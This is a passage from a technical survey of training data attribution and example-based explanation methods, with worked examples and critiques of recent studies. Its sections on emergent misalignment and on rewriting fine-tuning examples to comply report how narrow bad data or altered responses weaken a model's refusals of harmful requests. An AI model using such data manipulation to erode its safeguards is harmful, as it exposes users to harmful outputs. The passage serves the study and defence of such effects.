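The reversal works because the influence formula is symmetric. For a small step, training on text A changes the loss on text B by the same amount as training on B changes the loss on A. In the earlier model that predicts 5 from the labels 2, 4 and 9, suppose the test label is 6. Training one copy of the model towards 6 moves its prediction to 5.1, and training another copy away from 6 moves its prediction to 4.9. The loss on the label 9 is then 7.605 in the first copy and 8.405 in the second, a difference of 0.8. The differences for 2 and 4 are 0.6 and 0.2. Ignoring signs, the influence formula gives 4, 3 and 1 for the labels 9, 2 and 4, which are in the same proportions as the differences in loss.

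The label 9 moves the prediction towards 6, while 2 and 4 move it away. DABGO ranks labels by absolute value, so it puts 2 second without showing the direction of its effect.

DABGO needs no gradients for individual passages, but it must process the whole training corpus twice for each output. Berdoz and colleagues therefore tested it on small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. They used the *tail-patch* test from Chang and colleagues, which trains the finished model for one more step on the retrieved passages and measures how much the probability of the output changes. The table gives the average absolute change, in per cent, for the top ten passages. BM25 is a standard keyword search, and Gecko compares texts using numerical representations from a separate language model.

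| Method | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| Gecko | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| DABGO | 77.7 | 355.1 |

DABGO has a built-in advantage in this test because its score and the test both measure, in absolute terms, how training on one text affects the other. TrackStar's figures are barely above chance, but Berdoz and colleagues left out its correction for components shared by the prompts. Chang and colleagues had also omitted that correction for open-ended text.

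As a more independent check, Berdoz and colleagues trained new models after removing each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages for four generated texts from the Gutenberg data. Removing the passages DABGO chose raised the loss on the generated text more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. Four texts are too few to say how often this would hold.

### Three meanings of "source"

A person who asks for the source of an answer may want a text that states the same thing, to check the answer against. An author who suspects copying looks for text that resembles the output in wording or style. A developer who wants to stop the model from giving an answer needs to find the training text whose removal would change that answer.

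Suppose a model completes "The capital of the Czech Republic is" with "Warsaw". Probably no training text states this, and the text most similar to the output may well be "The capital of the Czech Republic is Prague". Yet the sentences whose removal would correct the answer could be ordinary ones about Warsaw. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) describe such an effect in *Under the Influence*. After they removed sentences about Warsaw from a training set, "Warsaw" no longer competed with the right answer to questions about other capitals, and the new model could answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic where the original had failed.

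Chang and colleagues measured how far the training passages that state a fact differ from those that influence a model's answer. They asked models to complete facts, such as the country Carleton College is in, and compared the passages found by TrackStar and by BM25. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more in the tail-patch test. Many of the influential passages did not state the fact but supported general expectations, such as which names or countries are common. The influential passages and those stating the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

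The tail-patch test measures the effect of adding a passage once more at the end of training. A passage the model has already learned well may have little further effect, even if the model would have answered differently without it. The test also resembles a gradient method evaluated at the last checkpoint, and this similarity favours TrackStar over BM25.

### Tests that compare scores with a known answer

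The most direct test is to remove the highest-ranked passages, retrain the model and measure its loss on the output. The test needs a control that removes the same amount of randomly chosen text, because removing any text can raise the loss.

Liu and colleagues trained language models further on 512 passages, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.845 for an influence method adapted to the AdamW optimiser and 0.833 for MAGIC. With 32 passages in each batch, the whole run lasted only 16 steps. Errors had little time to build up, so these figures cannot be extended to pretraining.

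The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests a whole set of attribution scores by removing many passages at once. The tester draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a new model on each. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores of its points. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' actual outputs, usually averaged over many test points. Ilyas and Engstrom's test of MAGIC, which removed random sets of training images, followed this principle.

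The three-label model has three subsets of two labels. The table uses the influence and TracIn scores from the earlier comparison of methods, where a positive score means that a label raises the prediction. The last column scores each label by its resemblance to the original prediction of 5. This score is the negative of the distance between them, so the labels 2, 4 and 9 score −3, −1 and −4.

| Labels kept | Retrained prediction | Sum of influence scores | Sum of TracIn scores | Sum of resemblance scores |
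|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 | −1.33 | 2.5 | −4 |
| 2 and 9 | 5.5 | 0.33 | 4.25 | −7 |
| 4 and 9 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 4.75 | −5 |
| **LDS** | | **1** | **1** | **−0.5** |

Scoring by resemblance fails because the label closest to the prediction is not the one that moves it most. Influence and TracIn both get a perfect LDS, even though one implies that the label 2 raises the prediction and the other implies that it lowers it. When the subsets are the same size, adding a constant to every score changes all the sums equally, which leaves the LDS unchanged. A high LDS is therefore evidence that the examples are in the right order, but not that their scores have the right signs.

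Chang and colleagues rule out this kind of test for full-scale pretraining because it requires repeated training runs. It is still feasible for small models and for fine-tuning.

Another test is to plant examples with a known effect and check whether the method finds them, as Koh and Liang did with flipped email labels. A planted group is usually more distinctive than a natural cause, so success shows only that the method can find something obvious. Results also depend on the number of other candidates. Chang and colleagues measured TRAK's *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first correct sentence. It was 0.401 with a few hundred candidate sentences per question, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. They attributed most of the drop to the lack of scaling and to the kind of gradient TRAK uses.

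The weakest test checks whether the top-ranked passages have a property that seems relevant, such as stating the same fact as the output. It needs no retraining, but the tester has to assume that the model learned the answer from text with that property.

### Removing a property and looking for it

Before scoring any method, Sindlinger and colleagues checked this assumption by retraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence they could find with that property. They trained one GPT-2-style model on the full data and another on the remainder, then kept only the questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. The removed sentences should contain the cause of the first model's correct answers to these questions.

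The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar questions tested which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, the largest full model was right 86% of the time. Removing the relevant sentences lowered this by 32 points to about 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Facts were much harder to isolate. The model trained on the full text got 20.5% right of the 3,221 facts for which Wikipedia had at least ten sentences mentioning both entities. Removing the supporting sentences lowered this by only 3.2 points, and 261 facts passed the check.

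The main measure was the share of removed sentences among the ten highest-ranked ones. To focus on the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one. The best results for each property in the largest models were:

| Property | Share of the top ten that had it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar constructions | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words that need a negation | up to 51% |
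| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. BM25, a keyword search, reached 100% for "himself" and "herself" because it can find the one word that separates the right sentence from the wrong one. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse than the best method on everything else.

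The remaining sentences were often relevant in a looser sense. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For Wikipedia facts, K-FAC's top ten contained both entities in 19% of cases and only one in 66%. Some of these single-entity sentences may be real causes, because Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed such sentences for rarer entities but did not count them as hits.

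Other hits look like errors. Of the top sentences, 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling every gradient to the same length stops large gradients from dominating, but it probably also favours such fragments, because one mention of a city accounts for most of the gradient in a sentence that short.

The factual results may also be too favourable. To save computation, Sindlinger and colleagues searched a sample of 5 million sentences, to which they added all the relevant ones, so fewer irrelevant sentences could outrank the relevant ones than in the full corpus. They used one random seed per training size. Even at this scale, the project took 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, and they estimate that repeating the reported experiments would take 730.

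### Disagreement between families of methods

The choice of method would matter less if different methods found the same passages. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods from four families, which used gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate model's text representations, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five tasks and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

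Methods often agreed with others in the same family, but mostly not with those in different families. One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on text representations.

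The predictor used a single number, the difference between one method's scores for the two documents, so for each test input it could in effect only keep or reverse that method's order. An accuracy of 65% therefore corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative.

This also affects how to read one of the main findings, that plain gradient similarity and the influence function predicted each other's pairwise choices well although their average rank correlation was negligible. The two methods probably agreed for some inputs and gave nearly opposite orders for others. Schoenegger and Roth conclude instead that methods can agree on pairs while disagreeing on the full ranking, but a full ranking consists of its pairs. A user could not safely replace one method with the other without checking whether their orders match or are reversed.

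Schoenegger and Roth advise anyone who filters documents before using an expensive method to choose a filter from the same family as that method, which is a reason to be cautious about using keyword search to shortlist documents for influence functions. However, their evidence comes from fine-tuning data, where most documents relate to the task in some way. In a pretraining corpus, keyword search may still be useful for removing the vast majority of unrelated text.

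The study did not retrain models, so it cannot show which family of methods was right. In the 60 comparisons read by hand, BM25 often matched documents because of repeated instruction templates. Gradient and representation methods sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which are the same type of response but on a different topic.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

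Developers often use influence scores to decide which data to change. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for fine-tuning data, which pairs instructions with model responses. The target behaviour was abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then retrained each model with the selected examples deleted, given double weight, or rewritten. The rewritten examples kept the original instruction but had a new response that either abstained or answered. They kept the data in the same order in every run.

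Deleting or upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them changed abstention in the intended direction, generally more than rewriting random examples in the same way. A repeat of the experiment tested refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's score on one benchmark, WJB-Harmful, where higher is safer. Training on the unmodified data gave 0.792.

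| Change | Examples predicted to strengthen refusal | Examples predicted to weaken refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting one selected group gave the same score as deleting the other. If the influence scores were accurate for changes of this size, the two deletions should have moved the result in opposite directions. The finding does not contradict the formula, which describes tiny changes in weight, but it makes the influence scores a poor guide to the effects of deletion.

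The rewriting results show that the selected examples were still good places to intervene, at least for strengthening refusals. In the last row, most of the effect came from the new responses, since rewriting random examples did almost as much damage. The selection mattered more on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the score was 0.416 after rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal and 0.631 after rewriting random ones. But teaching the model to refuse through the most influential examples lowered its score on XSTest, which checks that models answer harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

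### Attributing a concept instead of an output

A single output contains much more than the behaviour a developer wants to trace. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose answer encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

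Concept Influence replaces the output with a direction v in the activity of one of the model's layers. Researchers find this direction beforehand, for example by comparing the activity behind malicious and ordinary answers. If the layer's activity for a prompt x is a(x), the strength of the concept is v · a(x). With v = (0.6, 0.8) and activity (1, 2), it is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The influence of a training example z on the concept is

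I_v(z) = ∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the usual formula with the gradient of the concept's strength in place of the gradient of the output's loss. Conventions differ on the sign.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts that avoid the Hessian. The *vector filter* scores an example by v · a(z), the strength of the concept in the example itself. *Projection difference* subtracts from that score the strength of the concept in the model's own response to the same instruction. For example, if the concept's strength is 2.2 in one training response and 2.0 in the model's own response, the projection difference is 0.2. If the strengths for a second example are 1.5 and 0.1, the difference is 1.4. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but projection difference ranks the second higher because the model has more to learn from it.

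Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions. The last two figures exclude the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

The main tests concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless and half contained bad advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes, so this was a planted-example test. They ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they were.

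Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the ratings, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a worse model than training on everything. For insecure code, the rating was near 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on the selected part. The shortcuts worked well when the bad data resembled the test conversations, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

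Kowal and colleagues saw clear effects from removing data, but Luo and colleagues did not. The datasets may explain the difference. When half the examples share a planted fault, using a ranking to choose which examples to remove can eliminate a large part of the cause. In ordinary fine-tuning data, support for abstention may be scattered across many examples, so that removing 2.5% of them is too little to matter.

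A test on real data is less favourable to Concept Influence. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter worked best. Training on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil rating of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little data was kept and better when more than 10% was kept.

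Part of the vector filter's success may come from training on less data, because the rating rose with the amount of data used. The differences are also small on a 100-point scale. The filter is still a sensible first choice for a developer who can already describe the unwanted behaviour and find a direction for it, since it takes a minute per thousand examples and the developer can check whether it worked with one retraining run.

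## Choosing a few examples to show, including similar cases and prototypes

Developers cleaning a dataset can work through a ranking of several hundred examples, but someone who wants to understand one prediction will read perhaps five. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, argue against simply choosing the examples with the highest influence scores, because these are often outliers that rank near the top for many unrelated predictions, and they often repeat each other.

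### Leaving out near copies

Suppose three near copies of one training text have influence scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.87, and a different text scores 0.60. A list of the top three would show nearly the same text three times. A simple remedy is to subtract from each remaining text's score half its similarity to the text already chosen. After the 0.90 text is chosen, the second copy, with a similarity of 0.98, drops to 0.88 − 0.49 = 0.39. The different text, with a similarity of 0.10, drops only to 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so it comes second.

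The order depends on the size of the penalty. If the rule subtracted less than about a third of the similarity, the second copy would still come second. The rule also favours outliers, because they resemble nothing else. A mislabelled text with a score of 0.58 and no similarity to the first choice would incur no penalty and come second.

Schoenegger and Roth instead reward examples that represent other influential examples. They match every candidate with the most similar text on the list and add up these similarities to get the list's *coverage*. If the three copies have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, a list with only the first copy has a coverage of 1 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.10 = 3.06. Adding the second copy raises this by 0.02, and adding the different text instead raises it by 0.90. If the different text had two near copies of its own, adding it would raise coverage by about 2.7, whereas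 an outlier would add only 1.

Their rule then combines coverage with influence. At each step it picks the candidate with the highest value of

(gain in coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1−λ)

The cost is lowest for the most influential candidate. With λ = 0 the rule picks candidates in order of influence, and with λ = 1 it uses only coverage. For the four texts, with costs scaled from 1 to 4, the rule would still pick the second copy at λ = 0.5 but would pick the different text at λ = 0.75.

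### Scoring a set of examples together

To compare such rules without retraining, Schoenegger and Roth propose a *selection relevance score*. They take the gradient g of the loss on the output and try to rebuild it as a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients gᵢ. The weights tᵢ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The score, in decibels, is

10 log₁₀ [ average of ‖g‖² / average of ‖g − Σ tᵢgᵢ‖² ]

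where ‖g‖ is the length of g and the averages run over many outputs. At 10 dB the squared error is a tenth of the squared length of g, and at 0 dB the examples do no better than a list of zeros.

For a single output, let g be (1, 1). Any average of two copies with the gradient (2, 0) is (2, 0), which has a squared error of 2. The squared length of g is also 2, so the pair scores 0 dB. Replacing one copy with an example whose gradient is (0, 1.6) allows an average of about (0.9, 0.9), which raises the score to about 19 dB.

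Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a large set of instructions. For each of 1,000 test outputs, they ranked 86,600 training examples using two gradient-based methods (DataInf and LESS) and the keyword search BM25. From each ranking they selected sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples. They compared the plain ranking and their own rule with random choice and two earlier methods, DIVINE and AIDE, which add a reward for diversity. The table gives the results in decibels for sets of ten examples.

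| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | 22.08 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| Influence and coverage, λ = 0.5 | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| Coverage only, λ = 1 | −19.54 | −19.28 | 15.50 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

For BM25, "most influential" means sharing the most words with the output. The strategies ranked in a similar order when all four set sizes were combined.

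Taken at face value, the scores mean that ten random examples explain an output better than the ten most influential ones, and that the ten least influential explain it better still. Schoenegger and Roth argue that this makes sense for explanations meant to support a prediction, because removing the least influential examples is least likely to change it. A simpler reason may be that the score penalises long gradients as well as irrelevant ones. At −20 dB, the error is ten times as long as g, which is possible only if some of the selected gradients are at least nine times as long as g. An example with the gradient (10, 0) scores −19 dB for an output with the gradient (1, 0), although both point in exactly the same direction. Examples with gradients close to zero score about 0 dB whatever their content. Schoenegger and Roth report that other constraints on the weights did not substantially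 change the rankings in preliminary experiments, but if the weights could all be zero, the best fit would never score below 0 dB.

The BM25 results have the opposite problem. A score of 30 dB means a squared error of 0.001, which is hard to achieve with ten examples unless the training data contain near copies of some test items.

As a check, they ran a version of the tail-patch test, comparing one training step on the selected examples with one on random examples. The extra gain in the output's likelihood had a correlation of 0.09 with selection relevance across all sets. For sets above 0 dB the correlation was 0.58, which they take as support for the score. However, when they split these sets by method, the correlation was positive only for BM25, at 0.48 to 0.53. For DataInf and LESS it ranged from −0.06 to −0.42.

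The results still support removing near copies, because using coverage improved on the plain ranking for all three methods at λ = 0.5. They are weak evidence that people should see random or uninfluential examples.

### Similar cases and counterfactuals

Many tools instead choose examples that resemble the new input. The stored case closest to the input is called its *nearest neighbour*. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel tends to pair those with similar lighting and backgrounds, so the tools usually compare the activity of a hidden layer. Suppose the layer's activity is (2, 1) for a photograph of a new mole, and (2, 2) and (5, 1) for two stored cases. The distances are 1 and 3, so the tool shows the first case.

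With an ordinary neural network, this search happens after the prediction and does not affect it. Comparing the neighbours' labels with the network's output is a useful check. If eight of the ten nearest moles are benign and the network predicts "malignant", its final layers separate cases that the search groups together, and the dermatologist should know about the disagreement.

A *k-nearest-neighbours classifier* predicts the most common label among the k closest training points, so these examples do determine the prediction. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that the neighbours can still be a poor explanation. If each case has hundreds or thousands of features, a reader cannot see which features made the cases close.

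They therefore also study *counterfactual* examples, which are inputs close to the original that the model classifies differently. Changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 4 made their classifier label it a 9. An algorithm searches for a counterfactual after the prediction, and the result may not be a real case.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Nearest neighbours change with every input, but prototypes are a fixed set of typical examples, so a reader can study them once and use them for many predictions. One way to find prototypes is k-medoids clustering. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) explains that this method uses real data points as cluster centres.

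Typical examples make a dataset look more uniform than it is. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore add *criticisms*, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, looks for prototypes z₁ to zₘ whose distribution matches that of the data x₁ to xₙ. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) writes out the quantity to minimise:

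MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The *kernel* k measures how similar two points are. The first sum penalises prototypes that resemble each other, the second rewards prototypes that resemble the data, and the third does not depend on which prototypes are chosen. The algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the point that lowers MMD² most.

Suppose four moles have diameters of 1, 2, 3 and 9 millimetres. Two moles of equal diameter have a similarity of 1, which halves with every millimetre of difference. The 2 mm mole is the best single prototype because it gives the lowest MMD², 0.41, compared with 0.53 for the 1 mm or 3 mm mole and 0.90 for the 9 mm mole.

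To find criticisms, MMD-critic computes a *witness function* for the remaining points:

average similarity to the data − average similarity to the prototypes

When the witness function is far from zero, the prototypes misrepresent how common such points are. It is −0.06 for the 1 mm and 3 mm moles and 0.25 for the 9 mm mole, so the 9 mm mole is the criticism. The full method also has a term that keeps the criticisms from all being alike.

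Whether an example is a prototype or a criticism depends on how many prototypes the user asks for. Adding the 9 mm mole as a second prototype lowers MMD² to 0.15, compared with 0.22 for either of the others, so it becomes a prototype when the user asks for two. The criticism is then the 1 mm mole, which is not very unusual. MMD-critic always returns the number of criticisms requested, so readers should check the size of each criticism's witness value before treating it as an exception.

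*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. The criticisms were planes on white backgrounds or with unusual shapes, which shows by contrast that most planes in the dataset are airliners in the sky. The survey concludes that the sky is important for planes. This is true of the dataset, but MMD-critic chose the criticisms without using a classifier, so they cannot show whether a classifier uses the sky.

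Prototypes found this way are usually not used to make predictions. Computing the kernel from a network's hidden activity would make them typical of how that network represents the data, but they would still be found afterwards. The exception is a nearest-prototype classifier, which gives each input the label of its closest prototype. Kim and colleagues used one to evaluate their prototypes. They also ran a small study in which criticisms helped people, although *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports slightly better results with MMD-critic's prototypes alone.

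### ProtoPNet: computing the prediction from parts of examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built prototypes into an image classifier. In their network, ProtoPNet, each prototype stands for a part of a training image, such as the head of a bird. The sizes below are those given in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025). To classify a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, ProtoPNet works as follows:

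1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell contains D numbers describing that part of the picture.
2. Each prototype is also a list of D numbers. The network computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every cell.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, ln[(d² + 1)/(d² + 0.0001)], and keeps the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype.
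4. It multiplies these similarities by class weights and adds up the results for each class.
5. It converts the class scores into probabilities.

Each prototype is a list of D numbers, which a reader can't interpret. During training, ProtoPNet therefore replaces each prototype with the closest cell from a training image, so that it can show the matching patch of that image.

Suppose one prototype comes from a woodpecker's red cap and another from a sparrow's streaked wing. In a new photograph, the best matches have squared distances of 0.05 and 0.58, which give similarities of 3.0 and 1.0. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other. The woodpecker scores 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the sparrow 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which gives the woodpecker a probability of 95%. The model computes its prediction from these prototypes, so removing the cap prototype would change the scores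 to −0.5 and 1.0 and the prediction to "sparrow".

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as a similar network without prototypes. Training it requires only one label per image, not labels for the parts. However, ProtoPNet explains only its own predictions, so a hospital that already has a classifier would have to replace it to get these explanations.

The pictures can also mislead, even though the arithmetic is exact. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. But the convolutional layers combine information from a much wider area, so something outside the highlighted patch may have produced the match. A reader also cannot tell which feature made two patches match. The red cap might match because of its colour, outline or feather texture. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023)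 addresses this by changing the network so that each prototype corresponds to several training patches. If those patches are all the same shade of blue but have different shapes, the match is probably due to colour.

### MAPLE: weights for training points from a forest

For tables, Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, combine examples with feature scores. Their method, MAPLE, starts with a random forest of K decision trees. Each tree sorts the training points into groups, called leaves, by asking questions about their features. A training point xᵢ gets the weight

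w(xᵢ, x) = (1/K) Σ [1 if xᵢ and x share a leaf, otherwise 0] / [number of training points in x's leaf]

where the sum runs over the trees. Suppose there are two trees. In one, a new patient shares a leaf with patients A and B, and in the other with A, C, D and E. A's weight is (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.375, B's is 0.25, and the other three have 0.125 each. A forest's own prediction is the average of the labels with these weights.

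MAPLE uses the weights to fit a linear model around the new patient, and this model makes the prediction. The model uses only the features that were most useful for the trees' first splits. The explanation consists of the model's coefficients and the training patients with the highest weights.

The weights do not show how much each label contributed to the prediction, because the linear fit also depends on where the points lie. Suppose three training points have the feature values 0, 1 and 2 and equal weights, and the new point has the value 2. Raising their labels by 1, one at a time, changes the prediction by −0.17, 0.33 and 0.83 respectively. The labels have different effects despite the equal weights, and raising the first label lowers the prediction.

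MAPLE can be the predictive model itself, in which case it uses the weighted examples to make the prediction. It can also serve as a surrogate for another model if the user trains its forest on that model's predictions instead of the true labels. The weights then come from the surrogate, so a patient's high weight does not show that the patient influenced the original model.

Plumb and colleagues tested both uses on eight public datasets. When used to make predictions, MAPLE was at least as accurate as a random forest on seven of them. When used to imitate a support vector model, it predicted the model's outputs for slightly altered inputs better than LIME did on seven datasets, and the difference on the eighth was not statistically significant. With larger alterations, LIME was significantly better on the three datasets with the most features.

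The weighted examples can also show when the linear model is inadequate. If a model's output jumps at the age of 65, most trees will split the data near that age. For a patient of 64, nearly all the highly weighted patients will be younger than 65, and the coefficient for age may be close to zero because the output does not change with age among them. When the examples lie to one side of the input, an abrupt change may therefore be close by. Such a jump is less likely if the patients are spread evenly around 64.

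*Dual feature-based and example-based explanation methods* (Konstantinov, Kozlov and colleagues, 2024) uses mixtures of real cases to score both examples and features. The method takes the input's nearest neighbours, keeps those on the outer edge of the group, and creates new inputs by averaging them with random weights that add up to 1. It runs the model on these mixtures and fits a linear surrogate that predicts the model's output from the mixing weights. Each coefficient is the contribution of one neighbour, and a further calculation turns the coefficients into feature scores.

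For a linear model, each neighbour's contribution is the model's output for that neighbour. If the model is 3x₁ + x₂ and the neighbours are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the contributions are 0, 6 and 2, and the feature scores are 3 and 1. A large contribution therefore means that the model predicts a high value for that neighbour, whether or not the neighbour influenced training. Mixing real cases helps to avoid implausible table rows, but averaging two photographs produces an unrealistic image, like a double exposure.

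### Showing which part of an example matters

When an example has many features, the reader has to guess which ones are relevant. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, mark the features that matter for both an input and its nearest prototype, and call these features *alike parts*. They compute SHAP scores for both cases, square them, and divide each square by the total for its case. They then multiply the two results for each feature and keep the features whose product is above average. They find the prototypes and alike parts after the prediction, to explain an existing random forest.

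In the article's example on apple quality, ripeness has a SHAP score of 3.65 for the input and 3.16 for the prototype. It accounts for 0.49 of the input's total squared scores and 0.48 of the prototype's, and the product of these shares is 0.23. The product is 0.049 for sweetness and 0.013 for size. Only ripeness and sweetness exceed the average of 0.042 over all seven features, so the formula keeps those two. The article's table also keeps size, but the weights it lists do not follow from the printed formula and scores.

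The name "alike parts" can mislead, because the method compares the importance of features, not their values. For one person in a diabetes dataset, glucose counted as an alike part although the person's value was 100 and the prototype's was 171. Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature that raises the prediction for one case and lowers it for the other can count as alike. A display should show both values and the direction of each effect next to the marked feature.

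*COMIX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) links regions of a new photograph to regions of training photographs and uses the links to make the prediction. The classifier takes a provisional class from the most similar training image and selects a few internal features that are informative about that class. For each feature, it finds the training images with the closest values and counts their labels as votes. Heat maps show where the feature appears in the new image and in its matches, for example on the ears of two dogs.

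The matched images determine the final vote, but the provisional class determines which features take part. That class comes from a comparison of whole images, which the matched regions don't show. Sivaprasad and colleagues' proof that the explanation is sufficient for the prediction assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional class. A match means only that two images have similar values of one number, so the reader still has to judge from the highlighted regions what the images share.

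Neither approach measures what the model learned from a region of a training image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, estimate this by applying a feature attribution method to an influence score:

1. Compute the gradients of the loss on the test image and on a training image with respect to the model's parameters. The score S is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if both gradients point in the same direction.
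2. Compute how S would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly.
3. Average the results over noisy copies of the training image, and display them as a heat map.

A linear model that can be solved exactly illustrates the goal. The second feature is zero in every training point except (0, 2), whose label is 2. With a penalty of 1 on large weights, the model predicts 2.4 for the input (0, 3). The whole prediction comes from the second feature of the training point (0, 2).

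The map for a training image depends on the prediction being explained. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, the two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog with a sheep. The map highlighted the dog in the second image.

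Bacha and George tested the maps on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pairs of images. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each influential image, filled the rest with the dataset's mean, trained the network for one step on the result and measured the loss on the test image. Keeping the top fifth of the pixels lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random fifth raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically significant when 70% of the pixels were kept, and the complete image lowered the loss most, by 0.218. The influential images came from a part of the dataset that the network had not trained on, so the test shows which pixels would help the network if it trained on them now, but not which pixels shaped it in the past.

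They chose the cosine partly because influence functions tended to return outliers, and partly because it had done best in tests, including one that checks whether the top examples belong to the same class as the input. Examples from the same class are easier to accept, but a shared class is not evidence of faithfulness. In Koh and Liang's classifier of dogs and fish, for example, some images of dogs helped to classify a fish.

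The most useful case concerns something missing from the test image. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one such error, GradCAM highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight. The most influential training image showed a sheep with the square, and the map for that image highlighted the square.

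A ruler could cause the same error. If a network has learned to associate rulers with malignancy, it may give too low a probability to a malignant mole photographed without one. Hiding regions of that photograph would not reveal the problem, but a map drawn over the most influential training photographs might highlight their rulers. The developers could then cover the rulers in the training set, retrain the network and check whether the probability rises.

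## Testing whether regions or examples help people

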